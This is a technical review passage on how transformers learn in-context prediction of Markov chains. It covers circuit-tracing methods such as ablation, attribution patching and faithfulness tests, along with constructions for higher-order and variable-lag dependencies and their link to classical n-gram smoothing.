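Gibson and colleagues used a similar method to trace circuits in their Markov-chain models. They first drew the model as a graph in which an edge is a connection from one component to a later one. Each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so each term in that sum corresponds to an edge. Treating each attention block as a single component gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges.

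They then split each attention block into its query, its key and the weighted sum of values. Once the attention weights are fixed, the weighted sum is linear, so the second attention block's output can be separated into the parts copied from the embeddings, the first attention block's output and the first MLP block's output. This brings the total to 23.

| Where the edges end | Edges |
|---|---|
| Query and key of the first attention block | 1 each |
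| First MLP block | 2 |
| Query and key of the second attention block | 3 each |
| Second MLP block | 6 |
| Output matrix | 7 |

The procedure begins with an ordinary run on 512 sequences, which records the vector on every edge. For each edge in turn, Gibson and colleagues then replaced that vector with its mean over the batch. If $x$ is the receiving component's usual input and $x_{\text{src}}$ the part that arrives along the edge, the component now receives

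$$\tilde{x} = x - (x_{\text{src}} - \bar{x}_{\text{src}})$$

Everything else that reads from the same source still gets the original vector. If the edge ends at the second block's key, for example, the attention weights change but the values the block copies do not.

The importance of an edge is the KL divergence of the altered predictions from the original ones, averaged over the batch. Gibson and colleagues normalised these values and kept the edges above 0.25 as an initial version of the circuit.

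The draft rests on single ablations, so they also ablated all the omitted edges together and measured how far the predictions moved, then tried adding and removing single edges. They did this for four models, one for each candidate predictor. One draft needed no changes and the other three needed one or two. In the draft for bigram counting, one edge that had passed the threshold proved unnecessary, and another that had failed it clearly improved the restricted model.

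The finished circuit for bigram counting also differs from the textbook induction head. The queries, keys and values of the second attention block all come mainly through the first MLP block, but the written-out construction works without that block. This difference was not visible in the attention scores.

The four models were favourable cases. Gibson and colleagues traced the inferring circuits in models trained on 1,024 sources and the retrieving circuits in models trained on 32. Three of the four models were taken from the point in training when their outputs were closest to the relevant predictor. When Gibson and colleagues tested the circuit for retrieval from transitions in models trained on 64 and 128 sources, the restricted models performed poorly, and adding single edges helped only a little. The patching experiment still worked in both models. These models evidently passed on information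 about the source in the same way but depended on many more connections than the sparse circuit contains.

### How redundancy hides important heads

Suppose two heads each supply 2 to a logit that cannot rise above 2. Removing either head leaves the logit at 2, because the other still supplies 2, but removing both lowers it by 2. A researcher who ablated only one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

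In a real network, removing one of two similar heads can have little effect on the output. If both heads write the same vector and the residual stream contains little else, removing one halves the length of the sum, but the normalisation step restores it. Olsson and colleagues warn that similar heads may therefore mask each other's importance.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, averages a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added. Let $f$ be the logit for a given set of heads. With two heads there are two orders, and the first head's share is

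$$\psi_1 = \tfrac12\big[f(\{1\}) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(\{1,2\}) - f(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = 1$$

The second head also gets 1, and the shares add up to the full effect. However, the Shapley value doesn't show why the heads share the credit. If the logit were 2 only when both heads are present and 0 otherwise, each would again get 1, even though removing either would now reduce the logit by the full 2. To tell a redundant head from a necessary one, researchers still have to compare single removals with joint ones. The exact calculation also requires the result for every subset, and 23 edges have about 8.4 million subsets, so in practice researchers would have to sample them.

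MLP blocks also make ablations harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues suggest that removing a head with no meaningful role may still shift an MLP block's input enough to break some of its neurons. An MLP block that normally relies on two heads may also work reasonably well with one. They therefore regard their ablations as strong evidence in attention-only models but only suggestive in models with MLP blocks.

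Even the direction of an ablation's effect can be misleading. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Ablating most heads other than the induction heads appeared to increase this difference. They attribute the increase to the model having two ways to predict some tokens, from general knowledge of language and from the context. An ablation that damages the first way leaves more for the context to contribute. Suppose the loss is 4.0 nats at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, and an ablation raises these to 4.3 and 3.8. The model is worse at both positions, but its score has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. Anyone who uses this score should therefore report both losses as well as the difference.

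### Approximations for large models

Exact interventions soon become too slow. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that patching $k$ components on $n$ examples takes on the order of $nk$ runs. The number of edges grows even faster than the number of components. The same count that gave 15 edges for two layers gives 2,145 for 32 layers, even with all the attention heads in a layer treated as one component. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations on small models and estimated that the compute needed for a full set grows as about $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model 1,000 times larger would need roughly 10,000 times as much compute, and they did no ablations on their largest models.

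Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient. If $e$ is the vector on an edge and $L$ the quantity of interest, then

$$L(e_{\text{patched}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{patched}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Running the model once on each of the two inputs gives the vectors, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. *SAGE* (2024) points out that these three passes are enough for every edge in the model.

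The estimates can be far from the exact values. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two edge by edge and found a weak correlation, with $R^2 = 0.27$. On average, the approximation overestimated an edge's importance by about a factor of two. It still found circuits better than ACDC, an earlier automated method that patches edges one at a time and discards those that barely matter. Its ranking of the edges was evidently useful even though the individual scores were inaccurate.

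Gradients also fail on the two redundant heads. Together they supply 4 to a logit capped at 2, so a small change in either has no effect and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients can fix this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. As both heads rise together from 0 to 2, the logit grows only over the first half of that range, so each head gets a score of 1, the same as its Shapley value. But if only one head varies while the other stays at 2, the logit stays at the cap and the score is zero again. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradient with relevance scores, which it passes back through the network by different rules.

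Attribution graphs also track contributions, but from units smaller than heads. Researchers train a substitute for the MLP blocks in which only a few units are active at a time, so that each is easier to interpret. They then hold the attention patterns fixed on one prompt and calculate how much each active unit contributes directly to later units and to the output. The graph describes only the substitute's behaviour on that prompt, so researchers still have to check it by intervening in the original model. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also omits how the model computes where to attend, which is half of what an induction circuit does.

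### Testing whether a circuit is faithful

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour of the whole model on the task. Mueller and colleagues test this by giving every component outside the circuit its activation from a counterfactual input. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ is then

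$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

A larger circuit usually scores better, so Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. They then averaged how far faithfulness was from 1 across the ten sizes, so a score of 0 is best. This table gives some of their results for the apple sentences in two small models and for hard school science questions in a larger one, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

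| Method | Apple sentences, GPT-2 Small | Apple sentences, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
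| Similarity of outputs and inputs, with no intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average. Most surprisingly, exact patching scored 0.49 in Qwen, much worse than the approximations to it. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it scores each edge on its own, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. The second explanation is the redundancy problem again, but the approximations have that problem too. A method that learns which edges to keep by considering many together scored 0.03 on both small models, which was competitive but not the best.

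A low score in this table does not guarantee a small circuit. The average gives equal weight to every percentage point of size, so a method would also score 0.03 if its circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour with less than 3% of the edges and all of it with more. The score also depends on the ablation used to find the circuit. When Mueller and colleagues tested attribution patching on GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with counterfactual inputs. They expected such a gap because the test itself uses counterfactual inputs.

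The true circuit is unknown for most language models, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. They checked how often each method ranked an edge in that circuit above an edge outside it. The best method did so 81% of the time and exact patching only 28%, while random rankings did so 44% of the time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a follow-up competition on the same benchmark did particularly well by combining several methods or by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

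None of these scores directly measures how well the methods find circuits for in-context learning. Mueller and colleagues left worked examples out of the prompts because in-context learning is hard to separate from task-specific behaviour.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ranking components without counterfactual inputs. The method collects gradients from several paraphrases of each prompt, looks for directions that the paraphrases share, and ranks components by how large a part they take in those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, it matched or beat attribution patching. On sentences of the apple type, its top ten heads all belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand. But to evaluate the rankings, Zhang and colleagues still use corrupted inputs when they replace the highest-ranked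 components and record how quickly performance falls, so spare components could still hide the importance of those replaced.

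## Dependencies that reach further back or change between sequences

The induction head conditions on a single token, so it cannot go beyond bigram counts. In a Markov chain of order $k$, the transition table has a row for every possible run of $k$ tokens. With a vocabulary of three, that means 9 rows for order 2 and 6,561 for order 8. To predict well, a model has to find the earlier places where the same $k$ tokens occurred in the same order and count what came next:

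$$\hat P(\text{next} = j) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i = j,\ s_{i-1} = s_n,\ \dots,\ s_{i-k} = s_{n-k+1}\}}{\#\{i : s_{i-1} = s_n,\ \dots,\ s_{i-k} = s_{n-k+1}\}}$$

With a pseudo-count of one for each token, this is again the Bayes-optimal prediction under a uniform Dirichlet prior on every row.

### One head for each token of context

Suppose that A B A C A B B A came from a chain of order 2. The last two tokens, B A, occurred together once before, at positions 2 and 3, and C followed. The raw proportions therefore give C a probability of 1, whereas bigram counts gave B 2/3 and C 1/3.

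The most direct circuit has two heads in the first layer, one that copies the previous token and one that copies the token two steps back. In the second layer, the query at position 8 contains the current token, A, and the token before it, B. A single head compares this pair with the pair stored at each position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | B | A |
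| One step back | none | A | B | A | C | A | B | B |
| Two steps back | none | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Tokens that match | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If each matching token adds 5 to the score, position 4 gets 98% of the attention. If each adds 1, position 4 gets 38% and the partial matches get much of the rest. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* analyses this blending.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, prove that this works for any order $k$, with $k$ heads in the first layer, one in the second and no MLP blocks. Early experiments suggested that models needed the extra heads. Edelman and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, reported that single-head models could not beat bigram predictions on higher-order chains. If this held in general, a longer memory would require more heads.

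Rajaraman and colleagues found otherwise when they trained standard transformers for long enough. With one head per layer, two-layer transformers came close to the optimal loss on chains of order 4, and three-layer transformers did on chains of order 8, the highest order they tried.

### Doubling the reach with each layer

Extra layers can replace the extra heads. A first-layer head can mix each position's vector with the previous position's, so that each position has information about two tokens. If the second layer mixes in the vector from two steps back, each position covers four tokens, and a third layer that looks four steps back extends this to eight. Once each position covers $k+1$ tokens, a last layer can compare contexts as before.

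Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a limit on attention-only models. They assume that in every layer but the last, heads attend by position alone, whatever the tokens are. If layer $\ell$ has $H_\ell$ heads, the last of $L$ layers can single out matches of length $k$ only if

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) > k - 2$$

With one head per layer, two layers therefore fail from order 4 upwards and three layers from order 6. The depth they state for the doubling construction, $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers, conflicts with this limit because it allows three layers for order 6. It also allows a single layer for order 1, where the induction head needs two. The formula seems to omit the comparison layer, and adding one layer removes both conflicts.

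The trained single-head models exceeded these limits, so they must have used something that the theorem excludes. Rajaraman and colleagues point to the network's nonlinear parts, especially layer normalisation. The models may also have used attention that depends on the tokens, which the theorem assumes does not happen. The researchers checked this assumption on a model trained on order-1 chains and found that the first layer's attention hardly varied between sequences, but this may not hold at order 4.

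### Packing the past into one vector

A single head can store $k$ tokens at once if it attends to them with unequal weights. In the three-layer construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, the weight triples with every step back. Let $e(s)$ be a vector with a 1 in the entry for token $s$ and 0 elsewhere. The first layer then computes

$$u_n = \frac{e(s_n) + 3\,e(s_{n-1}) + \dots + 3^{k-1} e(s_{n-k+1})}{1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{k-1}}$$

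For $k = 2$, the context B A gives 1/4 in the entry for A and 3/4 in the entry for B, while A B gives the reverse. In general, each entry is a sum of different powers of 3 divided by a fixed total, and the powers correspond to the steps where the token occurred. The vector has one entry per token in the vocabulary, however large $k$ is.

The second layer computes a similar vector, $v_n$, from the $k$ tokens before position $n$, leaving out $s_n$ itself. In the third layer $u_n$ serves as the query and $v_i$ as the key, and the head should attend wherever the two are equal. A plain dot product does not guarantee this, as the running example shows:

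| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preceding tokens | A B | B A | A C | C A | A B | B B |
| Dot product with $u_8$ | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| The same with both vectors at length 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The raw dot product favours position 8, which follows B B, over the true match at position 4. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 fixes this, because only an exact match can then score 1. The rescaling loses no information here because the entries of each vector always add up to one. Layer normalisation can do the rescaling. It normally subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, but if the network stores each vector next to its negative, the mean is already zero and the only effect is the division.

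The weakness of this code is that it needs high numerical precision. When scaled to length 1, the vectors for a context of eight Bs and a context of seven Bs followed by an A have a dot product only about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ below 1, which is at the limit of what 32-bit arithmetic can register. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate, without a full proof, that the number of bits per parameter needs to grow only as $\log T + k$, where $T$ is the sequence length. For their attention-only constructions, $\log T$ is enough. A trained model that handles order 8 may well use a more robust code.

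Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, reduce the depth to two layers. The vectors $u_n$ and $v_n$ don't depend on each other, so two heads in the first layer can compute them side by side. Ekbote and colleagues then remove one of these heads as well, because the two vectors contain almost the same tokens. If $U_n$ and $V_n$ are the vectors before division by the total,

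$$U_n = e(s_n) + 3V_n - 3^k e(s_{n-k})$$

Multiplying by 3 moves every stored token one step further back, adding $e(s_n)$ fills the vacant place, and the last term removes the token that is now out of range. In the example, the tokens just before position 8 are B B, so $V_8$ is 4 in the entry for B. The formula correctly gives $12 - 9 = 3$ for B and 1 for A.

An MLP block between the two attention layers does this calculation. It must first identify the oldest token, $s_{n-k}$. That token's entry in $v_n$ is always above 2/3 and every other entry is below 1/3, so a threshold is enough to find it.

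"Two layers" here counts only attention layers. The MLP in this construction has several layers of its own, which offset part of the saving in depth. The saving in parameters is also modest. For three tokens and sequences of length 128, Ekbote and colleagues' formulas give 9,366 parameters for the three-layer construction and 6,720 for their two-layer one.

| Construction for order $k$ | Attention layers | Heads in the first layer | What it needs besides attention | Bits per parameter grow with |
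|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy each token separately | 2 | $k$ | nothing | $\log T$ |
| Double the reach | about $\log_2 k$ | 1 | nothing | $\log T$ |
| Pack, with a layer for each vector | 3 | 1 | layer normalisation | $\log T + k$ |
| Pack, with a head for each vector | 2 | 2 | layer normalisation | $\log T + k$ |
| Pack, with an MLP block for one vector | 2 | 1 | layer normalisation and a nonlinear MLP | $\log T + k$ |

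### What training finds

All five constructions show only that suitable weights exist, and we cannot tell from a low loss which solution a model learned. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained their two-layer models, the best known single-head construction still needed three layers.

The attention patterns of a trained model are more informative. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer, single-head model on random chains of order 3. Its first-layer attention weights increased from one to three steps back and dropped to zero beyond that. Equal weights would lose the order of the three tokens, so these unequal weights look like packing, although they need not follow powers of 3 exactly.

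Their proof about training is much narrower, covering only chains of order 1 and a reduced model in which gradient descent adjusts just the first layer's position scores and one number that scales the second layer's attention. They treat everything else as already close to optimal and leave the training dynamics for higher orders open.

### Learning a fixed dependency graph

The relevant token may not be among the most recent ones. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, generate sequences from a graph in which each position $i$ has at most one parent, an earlier position $p(i)$. They draw a new transition matrix for every sequence, which sets the probabilities of the token at $i$ given the token at $p(i)$. If $p(i) = i - 1$, the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain. If the parent of every even position is the odd position before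 it, the sequence is a list of input-output pairs. The graph is the same for all sequences, so a model can store it in its weights.

Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only models with one head per layer. To make the weights easy to read, they used a variant in which each head appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. After training, each position attended to its parent in the first layer. The second layer then averaged the tokens whose parent matched the current token. This is the induction circuit with a parent-token head in place of the previous-token head. They found the same pattern of weights for several graphs.

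Their analysis also explains how gradient descent finds the parent. Early in training, the update to the first layer favours attention from position $i$ to positions $j$ with a large value of

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\ s_i = s')\right] - 1$$

where $\pi$ is the transition matrix and $\mu_\pi$ its stationary distribution. For the parent, $g_{ij}$ equals a form of mutual information, a measure of how much one token reveals about another. Other earlier tokens are related to the token at $i$ only through its parent, so their values are lower. A Markov chain with the three-token matrix from the earlier examples contributes 0.29 for the preceding position and −0.16 for the one before that.

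The proof assumes that no transition probability is close to zero and that each position has at most one parent. It also assumes that the model has only two adjustable matrices and that the first layer is trained before the second. For positions with $k$ parents, Nichani and colleagues construct a model with $k$ first-layer heads, and in their experiments with two and three parents, each head learned a different parent. They have not proved that training produces this model, because a proof would have to show how the heads stop behaving alike.

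### Selecting the lag in each sequence

A stored graph is not enough if the relevant distance changes between sequences. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) use one transition matrix $P$ for all sequences, but each token depends on the token a certain number of steps back. They draw this number, called the lag, at random from a small set for each sequence. The model can memorise $P$ but has to infer the lag from the context. As in the retrieval strategy, it chooses among sources seen in training.

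Counting would also work in principle, since a chain with lag 3 is a special case of a chain of order 3. But with five tokens in the vocabulary, there are 125 possible contexts of length 3, about as many as there are tokens in one sequence. A model that has learned $P$ can identify the lag from much less data.

Their three-layer circuit is easiest to follow on A B A C A B B A, with the three-token matrix from before and possible lags of 1 and 2. In the first layer, every position attends to the tokens one and two steps back. The score for each is the logarithm of the probability that it would lead to the current token, and the softmax turns these scores into shares:

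$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{P(s_{i-k}, s_i)}{\sum_{l} P(s_{i-l}, s_i)}$$

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Transition probability at lag 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Transition probability at lag 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of attention for lag 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The second layer averages these shares over the past, which gives 0.68 for lag 1 and 0.32 for lag 2. The next token would depend on the A at position 8 if the lag is 1, and on the B at position 7 if the lag is 2. In the third layer, the last position's attention scores for these two tokens are the average shares for their lags multiplied by a number $\beta$. If $\beta$ is large, the last position attends almost entirely to position 8 and copies the A, which the output matrix converts into row A of $P$. D'Angelo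 and colleagues call this circuit a selective induction head.

Bayes' rule would multiply the transition probabilities instead of averaging shares. The products are 0.0136 for lag 1 and 0.00007 for lag 2, so lag 1 has a probability of 99.5%. The circuit reproduces that figure only if $\beta$ is about 15. The trained models learned large values of $\beta$, which made the selection nearly all-or-nothing. On long sequences, this selects the true lag as long as it has the highest share on average. D'Angelo and colleagues prove this for special cases, including any set of two lags, and otherwise rely on numerical checks.

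The first layer labels each share with the position it points to, so the lag-2 share from position 10 and the lag-1 share from position 9 both carry the label 8. A second-layer head that averaged over all positions would mix them up. To keep them apart, each head in that layer averages only every $m$-th position, where $m$ is the number of lags. Covering all the positions then takes $m$ heads, and a single head uses only about $1/m$ of the evidence.

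D'Angelo and colleagues trained models on sequences of 128 tokens with several sets of lags, such as 1 to 3, 1 to 5, and 1, 3 and 4. Given enough heads, the models predicted as well as a rule that picks the most likely lag and uses the matching row of $P$. For lags of 3, 5 and 7, the attention patterns in the first and third layers were nearly identical to those in the construction, while those in the second layer differed somewhat. Models with a single second-layer head did better than the single-head construction, by combining the evidence in a way the researchers could not interpret.

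Two-layer models failed with every tested combination of one or three heads per layer, and a fourth layer brought no improvement. However, these models were attention-only. In the construction by Ekbote and colleagues, an MLP block replaced an entire attention layer, so two layers with MLP blocks might still be enough here.

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, let several lags operate within the same sequence. The next token then has the distribution

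$$P(\text{next} = j) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \lambda_g\, P(s_{n+1-g}, j)$$

and the model must infer the weights $\lambda_g$, which differ between sequences. The optimal estimate has no closed form. In their construction the first layer stores each share under its lag instead of its position, so nothing gets mixed up and one head per layer is enough. The attention weights in the third layer then serve as estimates of the $\lambda_g$. They equal the result of one step of mirror descent, a method for improving a list of proportions while keeping them positive and their sum at one. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that this single step is a first-order approximation to the Bayes-optimal prediction. The models they trained from scratch closely matched the construction in both predictions and attention patterns, and deeper models performed about as well as several steps of the method.

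## Rare contexts and the smoothing of counts

A longer context allows a more specific prediction, but it has fewer earlier matches. In a sequence of 64 tokens over a vocabulary of five, each context of two tokens occurs about 2.5 times on average, and each context of three tokens about 0.5 times. Two or three observations can't include all five possible next tokens, so raw counts give at least two of them a probability of zero. In the running example, the order-2 context has only one earlier match, so raw counts give C a probability of one.

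### Two remedies from word counting

Researchers who built language models from word counts had the same problem. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, give the example of "burnish the". If this pair never occurs in the training text, raw counts give "the" zero probability after "burnish", which is clearly wrong. Smoothing is the general name for methods that correct such estimates.

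The add-one rule removes the zeros, but it treats all unseen continuations alike. "Burnish thou" gets the same probability as "burnish the", although "the" is a much more common word. The pseudo-counts also outweigh the data when the vocabulary is large. One of Chen and Goodman's vocabularies has 53,850 words, so for a word that has occurred 100 times, the add-one rule adds 53,850 imaginary observations to the 100 real ones.

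Jelinek–Mercer smoothing instead mixes the prediction from the full context with one from a shorter context. For bigrams it is

$$P(\text{next} = j \mid \text{current} = i) = \lambda\, \hat P_{\text{bigram}}(j \mid i) + (1-\lambda)\, \hat P_{\text{unigram}}(j)$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. For longer contexts the rule applies repeatedly, so a smoothed three-word model mixes its raw counts with the smoothed bigram model. As *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* explains, the shorter context often provides useful information when there is too little data for the longer one. Katz back-off, another classical method, uses the longest context that has any matches and turns to a shorter one only if there are none. When Chen and Goodman compared these methods on news text and other English prose, additive smoothing performed poorly, while Katz's method and a version of Jelinek–Mercer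 did consistently well.

The two remedies can also be combined. Chen and Goodman credit MacKay and Peto with a formula that adds pseudo-counts in proportion to the shorter context's prediction $p_j$:

$$P(\text{next} = j) = \frac{c_j + \eta\, p_j}{N + \eta}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of times $j$ followed the full context, $N$ is the number of times that context was observed, and $\eta$ is the number of pseudo-counts. This is the same as mixing with $\lambda = N/(N+\eta)$, so the longer context gets more weight the more often it has been observed.

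### An induction head with partial matches

The induction circuit counts exact matches only if its attention is strong enough to exclude everything else. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* works out what the circuit computes at moderate strength. The first layer has the usual $k$ copying heads, and a single head in the second layer compares contexts. The proof uses an attention-only transformer whose heads append their outputs to the residual stream, and its prediction is

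$$\hat P(\text{next} = j) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/V + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(j)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}, \qquad \beta_M = \sum_{r \in M} \beta_r$$

The sums run over match patterns. A pattern $M$ is the set of places, counted back from the most recent token, where an earlier context agrees with the current one. With $k = 2$ there are four patterns: both tokens match, only the more recent one, only the older one, or neither. $N_M$ is the number of positions whose preceding context matches the current one in exactly the pattern $M$, and $N_M(j)$ is the number of those positions that contain token $j$.

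The number $\beta_r$ is the attention score for agreement at place $r$. The scores add, and the softmax exponentiates their sum, so each agreement multiplies a position's weight. If one agreement multiplies it by 4, two such agreements multiply it by 16. The remaining terms, with $e^\kappa$, come from an optional token at the start of every sequence and are zero without it.

For a chain of order 1 with no start token, the tokens in the running example fall into two groups. The tokens after earlier As are B, C and B, and the tokens after anything else are A, A, B and A. If a match has four times the weight of a non-match, the total weight is $3 \times 4 + 4 = 16$. A gets 3 of this from its three non-matches, B gets $2 \times 4 + 1 = 9$, and C gets 4, so the probabilities are 3/16, 9/16 and 4/16. This prediction's KL divergence, measured against the transition matrix used earlier, is 0.03 nats,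 about the same as the add-one rule's.

The same numbers come from Jelinek–Mercer mixing. Give every token a weight of 1, which yields unigram counts, and then give each match the extra 3. The bigram proportions receive 9/16 of the total and the unigram proportions 7/16. In general, if a match weighs $w$ and there are $n$ matches among $N$ positions, the share of the bigram prediction is

$$\lambda = \frac{(w-1)\,n}{(w-1)\,n + N}$$

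With only one match among the seven positions, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.3. If the current token were new, $\lambda$ would be zero and the head would use only unigram counts, however large $w$ is. The paper contrasts this with Jelinek–Mercer weights, which it describes as fixed. In practice the difference is smaller, because the Jelinek–Mercer versions that Chen and Goodman tested grouped contexts by how often they had occurred and fitted a separate $\lambda$ to each group.

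There is a clearer difference for longer contexts. For order 2, with a weight of 4 per agreement, the positions of the running example that have two predecessors contribute as follows:

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Agreement with B A | none | both | none | recent only | none | older only |
| Weight | 1 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

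C now has a probability of 16/27, or 0.59, instead of 1. Position 8 gets extra weight because the token two steps before it is a B, even though the token just before it doesn't match. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing wouldn't use the matching B, because it shortens the context only from the older end.

### A start token as a fixed number of pseudo-counts

In the construction, the start token's vector has $1/V$ in every entry, so attention to it adds equal probability to all tokens. The start token's attention score does not depend on the current token.

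Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, and the start token has three times the weight of one match. The start token then adds the equivalent of one match to each token's count. If non-matches have negligible weight, the counts 0, 2 and 1 become 1, 3 and 2, which gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, the same as add-one smoothing. To add $\alpha$ pseudo-counts per token with a vocabulary of size $V$, the start token's score has to exceed that of a full match by $\ln(\alpha V)$.

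This table shows how the prediction for A, B and C changes with the weight of a match.

| Weight of a match relative to a non-match | Without a start token | With a start token worth three matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.19, 0.56, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.46, 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.05, 0.64, 0.31 | 0.19, 0.49, 0.32 |
| Very large | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 |

The start token also makes the prediction depend on the number of matches, whereas that number doesn't affect the simple averaging head's prediction. The start token receives half of the attention when there are three matches and 1% when there are three hundred.

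Partial matches can imitate pseudo-counts too, but less neatly. The number of non-matching positions grows with the sequence, so the weight of a match has to grow as well to keep their combined influence constant. For order 1 the paper derives a weight of roughly

$$w \approx 1 + \frac{T-2}{\alpha V}$$

where $T$ is the sequence length. For add-one smoothing over three tokens, $w$ should be about 34 at 100 tokens and 334 at 1,000. A head with one fixed attention strength can therefore be well adjusted for only one length. Even then, the pseudo-counts follow the token frequencies in the context instead of being equal, so the match with the add-one rule is approximate. The formula for higher orders also assumes that all contexts are equally common and independent, which the paper itself calls coarse.

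### Independent and related rows

How the experimenter draws the transition table determines whether it helps to borrow from shorter contexts. Under the independent prior, each row is drawn separately from a Dirichlet distribution, so what followed A A is no evidence about what will follow B A. Adding equal pseudo-counts is then optimal if the Dirichlet is symmetric.

The hierarchical prior relates the rows to one another. It starts with a single distribution over tokens, then draws a row for each single token around that distribution, and finally draws a row for each pair around the row for the pair's more recent token:

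$$\theta_{A} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\eta_1\, \theta_{\text{base}}), \qquad \theta_{BA} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\eta_2\, \theta_{A})$$

The rows for A A, B A and C A therefore all resemble the row for A. The larger $\eta_2$ is, the closer the resemblance. If $\eta_2$ is 5 and someone reveals that the row for A is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the best prediction after B A in the running example is

$$\frac{(0,\,0,\,1) + 5 \times (0.1,\,0.6,\,0.3)}{1+5} = (0.08,\ 0.50,\ 0.42)$$

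This is MacKay and Peto's formula again. In the actual task, the row for A is also unknown, and the average over all its possible values has no simple closed form.

### What the experiments found

The experiments in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* use chains of order 2 over five tokens. Every Dirichlet parameter is 1 under the independent prior, and $\eta_1 = \eta_2 = 5$ under the hierarchical prior. The researchers compared the written-out construction with a trained model of the same simplified architecture and with a standard two-layer transformer, which had 64 entries per position, an MLP block and layer normalisation. Training took a million steps with 32 sequences each, and the loss covered only the prediction after the last token. For the hierarchical prior, they trained models at nine sequence lengths from 32 to 1,024, with three random seeds.

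The researchers measured the KL divergence from the true row. Under the independent prior and without a start token, the construction with $\beta = 100$ behaved like raw counting and did badly on short sequences. When they instead adjusted $\beta$ to the sequence length, the construction came close to the Bayes-optimal add-one rule, and so did the trained model. With a start token, the construction was nearly optimal even at $\beta = 100$, and the trained model again performed similarly.

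Under the hierarchical prior, all three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly beat smoothing with equal pseudo-counts, whatever fixed number was used. The construction had only two trainable numbers in this test, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so partial matching accounts for most of the larger models' gain. The size of that gain is hard to say because the paper plots these divergences without tabulating them.

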